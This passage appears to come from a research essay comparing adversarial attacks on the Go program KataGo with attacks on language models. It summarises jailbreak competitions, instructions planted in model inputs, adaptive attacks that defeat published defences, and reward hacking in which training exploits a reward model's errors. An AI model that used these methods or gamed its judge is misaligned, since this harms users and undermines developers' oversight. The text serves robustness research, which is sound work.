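The ninth adversary had learned from games against every earlier stage of the repair, an advantage that an outside attacker would not have. The researchers therefore trained a new adversary with access only to the final network, starting from the same early version as the gift adversary. After a total of 1,401 GPU-days, it won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% when KataGo used 4,096.

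This adversary had independently learned to build rings, with an unusual trap. Many of the rings included a *bamboo joint*, two pairs of stones separated by a one-space gap. This connection is normally secure, because if the opponent plays at one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays at the other. The adversary surrounded the ring until it was almost out of liberties, then threatened to cut the joint. KataGo made the usual connecting move, which filled one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captured the whole ring. KataGo could have saved it by capturing one of the many adversary stones with a single liberty left.

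A second new adversary, which started from the original ring-building adversary, gave similar results. It won 91% of its games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

Both fresh adversaries failed when KataGo used a normal amount of search, which is good evidence that the repair made it harder to attack. But the ninth adversary's wins show that the weakness was still there. That adversary had trained against KataGo using at most 512 visits, yet its method still worked at 65,536. With more training, the fresh adversaries might have found something similar, as the original adversary did after a long period without improvement.

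The ninth adversary also won 36% of its games against KataGo's own December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, despite never having trained against that network. The adversary trained to beat the December 2023 network won only 5% against the final network of the nine rounds. The more intensive nine-round training may therefore have covered more kinds of ring than Wu's did, although one comparison in each direction is weak evidence.

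### Why defence is both cheap and expensive

Over the nine rounds, the defence phases took 282 GPU-days and the attack phases took 5,114, so attacking used about 18 times as much compute as defending. In the first round, KataGo's win rate stopped improving after 14 GPU-days. These figures seem to favour the defender.

Yet training new adversaries has taken much less computation than training KataGo. The fresh adversary that won 81% of its games took less than 5% as much as the network it beat. The gift adversary took about 6%, the adversary with the oblong ring 9%, and the ninth adversary 26%. These figures include the training of the earlier adversaries from which the new ones started. They also use a later, higher estimate of the computation used to train KataGo, which would put the original adversary at 10% instead of the 14% given earlier.

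The findings are compatible because they compare the attack's compute with different baselines. The attack's thousand GPU-days is a lot compared with the few dozen needed to learn a defence, but little compared with the tens of thousands used to train KataGo.

The low compute figure for defence is also misleading, because it leaves out the work of finding an attack to train on. In the nine rounds, the researchers played both sides, which took an average of about 600 GPU-days per round. Wu needed less because the researchers gave him their game records. A company that wanted to repair its program before anyone attacked it would have to find the attacks itself.

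The attacker also needs only one method that the defender has missed, and there may be a great many. Wu's list under *Beyond the Board* gives some ways ring fights can differ. The ring may be small or large, solid or loosely connected, with a big eye, a small one or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and there may be another ring inside the first. Ten such features with two possibilities each would give 2^10, or 1,024, combinations.

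If each combination needed its own 600-GPU-day round, covering them all would take about 614,000 GPU-days, or 28 times the compute used for the 2022 network. This estimate is far too high if learning about one kind of ring helps with others, as it surely does to some extent. But it shows why the compute needed for full protection depends on how well the network generalises from the examples it gets.

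### Patch it, or expect more of the same

When the ring attack first appeared, people disagreed about what it meant. Some thought it was a curiosity that exploited a specific gap in a specific type of network. They thought more training would almost certainly close the gap, and developers could patch any others that turned up. Others thought such weaknesses were inherent in deep learning, and Go was an unusually clear place to demonstrate them.

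If patching works, each repair should last, and new attacks should become rarer and take more effort to find, until hardly anyone succeeds. If the problem is inherent, people should keep finding new attacks with modest effort, including some unrelated to earlier ones, and changing the type of network should not prevent this.

After the repairs, old attacks stopped working and stayed that way. Each repair also apparently removed some weaknesses without adding many new ones. In the nine rounds, adversaries that beat one version of KataGo generally beat all the previous versions too. If the repairs had merely replaced old weaknesses with new ones, adversaries trained against later versions should often have failed against earlier ones. KataGo may also have been generalising better. When Wu added new ring positions from another adversary in 2024, that adversary lost its effectiveness much faster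 than the original adversary had the first time.

New attacks nevertheless kept appearing. Further training during 2023 did not solve KataGo's ring problem, and the gift attack showed that another weakness remained besides rings. A program built from transformer layers also had the ring weakness, so the weakness is not specific to convolutional networks.

It is unclear whether new attacks are taking more compute to train. The fresh adversary needed about 500 GPU-days to win most of its games against the repaired network at 256 visits, which was sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the unrepaired one. At 4,096 visits, the repaired network was much harder to beat. The nine attack phases used between 238 and 1,195 GPU-days with no steady trend, but the researchers stopped them for different reasons, so the figures can't be compared as if the attacks were equally good.

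David Wu says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the research problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a neural network reliable on all of them. He says people can often understand the idea after a few examples, while networks seem to need examples of nearly every variation, and some combination will always be missing.

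By the tests set out at the beginning, the ring problem is a systemic weakness. It covers many positions, several separately trained programs share it, and it returns in new forms after each patch. The gift problem looks more like an ordinary bug so far, since a little more search defeats it and one patch stopped the only adversary known to use it. These results don't show that all deep learning has systemic weaknesses, because almost every program tested learned Go by self-play, and rings are rare in all their training games.

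A stronger test would continue the rounds of attack and defence, then give several new adversaries as much computation as KataGo received. If they all failed at a normal amount of search, the case for patching would be much better. The lack of reported attacks since 2024 is weak evidence either way, because few people have a reason to devote a thousand GPU-days to beating a Go program.

### Other ways to train

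*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests several alternatives to the two repairs but tests none of them.

Instead of using ordinary self-play, a program could train against a large population of opponents, including some whose only purpose is to exploit it. This directly addresses the problem that a copy of the program shares its mistakes. DeepMind used a league of this kind to train AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. But the method helps only if one of the opponents discovers rings, and even an adversary trained only to beat KataGo needed hundreds of GPU-days to find a ring attack that worked when KataGo used a lot of search. Wang and colleagues expect such methods to require more computation than self-play.

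The same difficulty applies to a team of differently trained programs that choose moves together. A team can correct a mistake that only some of its members make, but every strong Go program that researchers have tested misjudges rings, so a team of them could easily choose the wrong move.

DeepNash, another DeepMind program, aims for an equilibrium strategy instead of just trying to beat its latest opponent. It learned the board game Stratego, in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces and whose tree of possible games is 10^175 times larger than that of Go. Its training method is one of several that prevent cycling through the same strategies, and that work well in small games such as rock-paper-scissors. DeepNash's success shows that this approach can scale to a very complicated game, but not that the resulting program is hard to exploit. Testing that would require training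 an adversary against it, because an approximate equilibrium could still contain large errors in positions that training seldom reaches. Poker programs have beaten professionals with a different method, counterfactual regret minimisation, but it is difficult to apply to games with as many positions as Go.

Other proposals would keep adversarial training but use less computation to find attacks. This makes sense because attacks took about 95% of the computation in the nine rounds. In *latent adversarial training*, the attacker alters the numbers inside the network instead of looking for a sequence of moves that produces them. *Relaxed adversarial training* similarly doesn't require the attacker to produce a complete, playable attack. If either worked, KataGo could practise against far more attacks with the same amount of computation. But it might learn to resist internal states that no real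 Go position can produce and still misjudge real rings.

A developer could also update the program in response to attacks. Training an adversary takes an enormous number of games, which a company running the program on its own servers might notice. This wouldn't protect KataGo, because anyone can download a copy and attack it in private. It also wouldn't stop someone who had already learned the attack elsewhere and needed only a few games.

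### KataGo's defences in 2026

The May 2024 network is the latest one the researchers have published an attack on. It wasn't the strongest KataGo network at the time, because a larger design had just come out, but their modified software couldn't run that design without further work. KataGo has continued to train since then, and no published test of its 2025 or 2026 networks has been found.

KataGo has also begun to use transformers. The May 2026 release notes for *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* list experimental support for training them, though the playing program could not yet run them. The first transformer networks followed within a few months. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that its service has switched to the strongest of these networks and now makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. The company is describing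 its own product, and its claim concerns ordinary games, not games against an adversary.

The 2024 attack on a transformer is weak evidence of how KataGo's new transformers would do, because that network was much weaker than KataGo and its training included none of the special ring positions. KataGo's transformers may well do better if their training data include years of such positions. Still, every strong Go network that researchers have attacked with a newly trained adversary has lost to it, at least with modest search. It would be surprising if the newest networks were the first not to lose, and more surprising if nobody could beat them with some kind of ring.

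A smaller change may help people who use KataGo to review games. In October 2025, its developers added an optional feature that saves what the program learns from exploring a line of play. If a user follows a line far enough for KataGo to find a good move it had missed, then goes back, the program is much more likely to find that move from the earlier position. A user who already suspects that a ring is in danger could presumably use this to lead KataGo to the capture. The feature is off by default, and it wouldn't help in a real game, where nobody can point out the danger.

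## Evidence from language models trained with reinforcement learning

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude first learn to predict the next token in an enormous collection of human text, a stage called *pretraining*. Developers then usually train the model on examples of good answers, and many developers finish with reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is correct, or from a *reward model*, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

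A language model therefore learns only partly through reinforcement learning, while KataGo learned almost everything from its own games. The model may handle a situation that never came up in reinforcement learning if its pretraining data described something similar. But its inputs are far more varied than Go positions, since a user can type anything. Its developers also choose most of the requests used in reinforcement learning, so unless they add an adversary, nothing in training steers the model towards situations they didn't think of.

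Failure is also harder to define for language models than for agents that play games. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI models with requests for harmful help, and even human evaluators often disagreed about whether the answers were acceptable. If someone asks how to plagiarise an essay, for example, it can be unclear whether a reply gives general information or enough detail to help. The automated attacker in the study often reworded a request until it had no obvious harmful purpose. Answering it was then arguably correct, but the grader still compared the answer with the original request and counted a success for the attacker. Some of the failures recorded in studies like these therefore reflect disagreement about which answers are acceptable.

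### Do larger models resist hostile inputs better?

The largest study of this question, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, including Adam Gleave, 2024), mostly uses tasks with a clear right answer, which avoids the problem of definition. The researchers trained language models to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. They then altered texts that a model had classified correctly, without changing the right answer, and counted how often the model got them wrong. The models came from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network) and the newer Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion).

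Larger models resisted the attack better on some tasks but not on others. With film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. With spam, a Pythia model of 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about a fiftieth of its size. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

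Larger models benefited more from each example in adversarial training. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, but more computation, to bring the attacks down to a given success rate. They also kept more of their protection when the researchers changed the attack slightly, but no model reliably kept it when the attack changed more. KataGo likewise learned to defend one shape of ring and then lost to an attack that used another.

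Howe and colleagues also asked who gains when both sides spend more. Let *D* be the computation spent on adversarial training and *A* the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. On a graph with logarithmic scales their results lie close to straight lines, which means that roughly

$$A = kD^{\,s}, \qquad s<1$$

If *s* were 0.5, doubling the defender's computation would increase the computation the attacker needs by only 41%. An attacker who also doubled would gain an advantage, and this was true at every model size tested. But *k* was higher for larger models, so a defender who also keeps increasing the model's size might eventually win, though this extrapolates from models that are small by current standards.

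Later results are also mixed. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) gave 21 pretrained models tasks with worked examples, some of which had wrong answers. Models with greater capacity tolerated more wrong examples, provided they could do the task. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that larger models tended to resist attacks better, but with only seven models the trend could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 62% of the time against one model with 7 billion parameters and 18% of the time against another with 8 billion, so differences in training probably mattered more than size.

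The benefit of model size also depends on the attack. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tried to get harmful answers from Qwen2.5 models, allowing ten attempts per request. The success rate of a computation-heavy attack that needs the model's weights fell from 99% against the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 73% against the 7-billion-parameter model. The success rate of an attack using stock prompts, which takes little computation, fell only from 99% to 94%. Reaching a 50% success rate with the first attack took 20 times as much computation against the larger model, mostly because that model has 14 times as many parameters and each step of the attack therefore takes about 14 times as much computation. The attacker needed only slightly more steps.

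These are all small models that anyone can download. The best evidence about leading commercial models comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute held in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, and about 62,000 of those attempts (3.4%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded repeatedly against every model. When the organisers reused the best attacks, most models failed in nearly all of the 44 test scenarios within 10 to 100 tries.

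Robustness in the competition was only weakly related to a model's size or general ability. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but was not correspondingly harder to attack. Developers have since replaced these models, so the failure rates are out of date. Still, the comparison is good evidence that greater capability had not eliminated the problem by early 2025.

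### Does more reasoning help?

More search helped KataGo resist the ring attack, but it still lost most of its games at ten million visits per move. The nearest equivalent to search in language models is *reasoning*, in which a model writes out its working before it answers. Developers can let a model write more, just as KataGo's users can let it search longer.

Zaremba and colleagues tested this with two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one test, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. For any fixed amount of effort by the attacker, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. When the attacker wanted seven times the correct answer, the rate rose before it fell, apparently because the model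 needed some reasoning to work out what the attacker wanted.

More reasoning did little to stop an automated attacker that could keep rewording the ambiguous requests for harmful help. It helped somewhat more against human attackers. Forty people tried to get o1-preview to break OpenAI's content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Each average comes from only 20 successful attacks, so the differences between neighbouring levels mean little, but the gap between the lowest and highest is probably real. Even so, having to make twice as many attempts would stop very few attackers.

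Tong Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test with 12 models that anyone can download, varying the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With longer reasoning, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of instructions planted in its input to about 75%, and from protecting a secret 60% of the time to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. The gains may be partly due to the models' poor performance at 100 tokens, where the researchers cut off their reasoning and made them answer at once.

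The effect reversed when Wu and colleagues counted unwanted content in the reasoning itself as a failure. Longer reasoning gives such content more chances to appear. If each token had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing it, the chance that it would appear at least once would be 1% in 100 tokens and 80% in 16,000. In their tests with planted instructions, one model's score fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning got longer. Unwanted content in the reasoning matters if an attacker can read it or if the model can act on it, for example by using a tool before it finishes reasoning. If only the final answer matters, reasoning that includes a bad instruction and then rejects it is not a failure.

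McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, propose that reasoning helps a model resist hostile input when the parts of that input resemble its training data, because the model can then understand the input well enough to apply its instructions. They note that when Zaremba and colleagues showed a version of o1 deliberately altered pictures, the most reasoning tested reduced the error rate only from 46% to 39%. In their own tests, a reasoning model that can interpret pictures gained little from extra reasoning until they trained its visual component on altered images, after which extra reasoning helped significantly.

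KataGo's search also relies on the network that misjudges rings of stones, but unlimited search would eventually correct the error. A language model's written reasoning has no such guarantee, because every step comes from the same network that may have misread the input.

Other recent findings are also mixed. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that most reasoning models stick to correct answers under repeated challenge better than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. In the 2025 competition, turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, while longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini's robustness. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tested eight models that reason through internal numbers instead of written words. All eight lost at least 80% of their accuracy under attack and were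 generally less robust than models that write out their reasoning.

Good results against a fixed set of attacks can be very misleading, as they were for the patched versions of KataGo. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 defences for language models. Most of these defences had originally let through almost no attacks, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

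### When the model being trained is the attacker

When a learned reward model scores a language model's answers during reinforcement learning, the training can act as an adversarial search for the reward model's errors. The reward model is trained on a limited set of answers, mostly of the kind that existing models write. If it gives some unusual kind of answer an undeserved high score, reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards that kind of answer. The scores then keep rising while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls, which researchers call *reward over-optimisation* or reward hacking.

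Developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If *r(y)* is the judge's score for answer *y*, *π₀* is the starting model and *β* is the strength of the penalty, training seeks the policy *π* that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The best possible policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

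$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives a certain kind of bad answer once in 10,000 times, and the judge scores it one point higher than every other answer. With *β* at 0.2, the best policy gives that answer about 1.5% of the time. With *β* at 0.1, it does so 69% of the time, so a mistake too rare to notice when testing the judge has become the policy's usual behaviour. Ordinary training steers the policy towards answers that the judge scores wrongly, whereas in Go researchers had to train a separate adversary to steer games into positions that the agent played badly.

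Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, measured how easy such judges are to fool. They took 100 prompts, each with one good answer and three worse ones that every judge tested had ranked below it. A program then edited each of the 300 worse answers to try to make it outscore the good one. Against an ordinary reward model, three kinds of editing succeeded with 93%, 95% and 99% of the answers. Against a reward model trained with a combination of adversarial methods, the first two succeeded with 63% and 65%, but the third still succeeded with 97%, though it needed more edits.

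The program could try hundreds of edits at each step, but a policy in training does not. These figures therefore show that the judge makes many mistakes that could be exploited, but not how often a policy would learn to exploit them. To test that, Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning, using either the ordinary judge or a hardened one. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the trained models' answers on 1,774 prompts.

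Under the weaker of two penalties, the policy trained with a moderately hardened judge won 46.3% of comparisons with the policy trained with the ordinary, easily fooled judge and lost 42.6%. It had also moved less far from the starting model, so the improvement was real but small. Even the policy trained with the ordinary judge beat the starting model, by 55.5% to 39.2%. Gemini's ratings suggest that this policy gained more from training than it lost by exploiting its judge's mistakes, but Gemini is also a learned judge and could share some of those mistakes.

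### Is more human feedback enough?

In 2023, Gleave and Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, discussed online how much this matters. Gleave's organisation had set out its concern in the essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many plans for making advanced AI safe rely on helper systems that judge or check the main one. The essay rates the risk as high when the main system learns by reinforcement from a helper's scores, since fooling the helper can then earn it more reward, but as low to medium when the main system only imitates examples, since it then gains nothing by fooling a helper.

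Greenblatt doubted that this was a serious problem. When a policy exploits a mistake in the judge, people can mark the resulting answers as bad and retrain the judge. If the policy then finds another mistake, people can correct that too. He thought that having a judge that is easy to fool mainly means developers need human feedback more often, and they already have strong commercial reasons to make better use of that feedback. He thought the same argument would apply to more elaborate schemes in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems. He also saw no reason why learning to exploit a series of different mistakes should change a model's general behavior.

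Gleave mostly agreed about the ordinary case, where people can recognise a bad answer. At worst, he wrote, the policy would move from one exploit to the next and be useless, but probably not very dangerous. He thought the extra feedback could still be a big problem, because the amount needed might grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task instead of in proportion to it. If some tasks needed too much feedback, economic pressure would push companies to train for them anyway, using less reliable measures of success.

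Their main disagreement was about tasks whose results are too complicated for people to judge. People can't supply the correction that Greenblatt's argument relies on if they can't tell that an answer is bad. Gleave suggested, on Greenblatt's behalf, that a judge could learn to answer "I don't know" when given an input designed to fool it, and people could use other methods for those cases. This might be easier than making the judge robust, but recognising such inputs is also an unsolved problem.

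In the experiment by Tamber and colleagues, a judge that made many mistakes still produced a better model, which supports Greenblatt on the ordinary case. KataGo's repairs give some support to Gleave's worry about cost. The rules of Go determine when a group has been captured, so every correction was reliable, yet the program was still losing to rings after nine rounds of attack and defence. Neither result covers the case Greenblatt and Gleave disagreed about most. Testing that case would take an experiment in which the people giving feedback can't recognise the bad answers but the researchers can, perhaps because the researchers have hidden the correct answers.

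### What reinforcement learning adds

Ehghaghi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether reinforcement learning causes these failures, because they attacked the same model after each stage of its training. They used Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers published a version from every stage. The table shows how often three attacks produced a harmful answer within ten attempts, across 200 harmful requests.

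| Stage of training | Attack using the model's weights | Attack by another language model | Stock prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Examples of good answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The first row is hardly a failure, since nobody had yet trained the model to refuse anything. Reinforcement learning made the model much more vulnerable to stock prompts but barely changed the results for the other two attacks, where most of the damage came from the previous training stage, which involves no trial and error. The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that passed automatic checks, and Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this may have made careful refusals less of a priority. Alternatively, any further training on other goals might have made the model less likely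 to refuse. To find out, someone would have to give one copy of the model reinforcement learning and another copy the same amount of ordinary training on similar material.

A second comparison is of reinforcement learning meant to make a model safer. In Qwen3-4B, it reduced the success rate of attacks by another language model from 98% to 75% and of stock prompts from 86% to 83%, but the success rate of the attack using the model's weights rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the safety training used hostile requests in natural language, while this attack produces strings of text that no person would write. The result is what one would expect if training corrects a model's behavior only in the situations it covers, though it comes from a single pair of models.

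Many of these failures occur without reinforcement learning. The models that Howe and colleagues tested on spam and film reviews had learned from labelled examples, as had a search model based on the older language model BERT, which Tamber and colleagues tested. Their editing program got irrelevant passages to the top of the search model's results at least 99.7% of the time. Image classifiers, which also learn from labelled examples, have shown similar weaknesses since at least 2013. Neural networks in general therefore seem prone to fail on unusual inputs.

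The role of pretraining is harder to assess. Pretraining gives a model the knowledge needed for a harmful answer, and later training has to teach the model to withhold that knowledge however a request is phrased. In the 2025 competition, the same attacks tended to work on models from the same developer, just as rings worked against separately trained Go programs. Related models may share pretraining data, later training methods or both, so the competition can't show which is responsible.

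Reward over-optimisation is the failure most closely connected to reinforcement learning, but the mistakes of the judge, the model that scores answers, still come from ordinary training on examples. Reinforcement learning favours answers that the judge overrates, and other methods can do that too. Suppose a developer generates 10,000 answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. If a flaw affects one answer in 10,000 on average, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them has it. If the judge overrates that answer enough, the developer will keep it without using any reinforcement learning.
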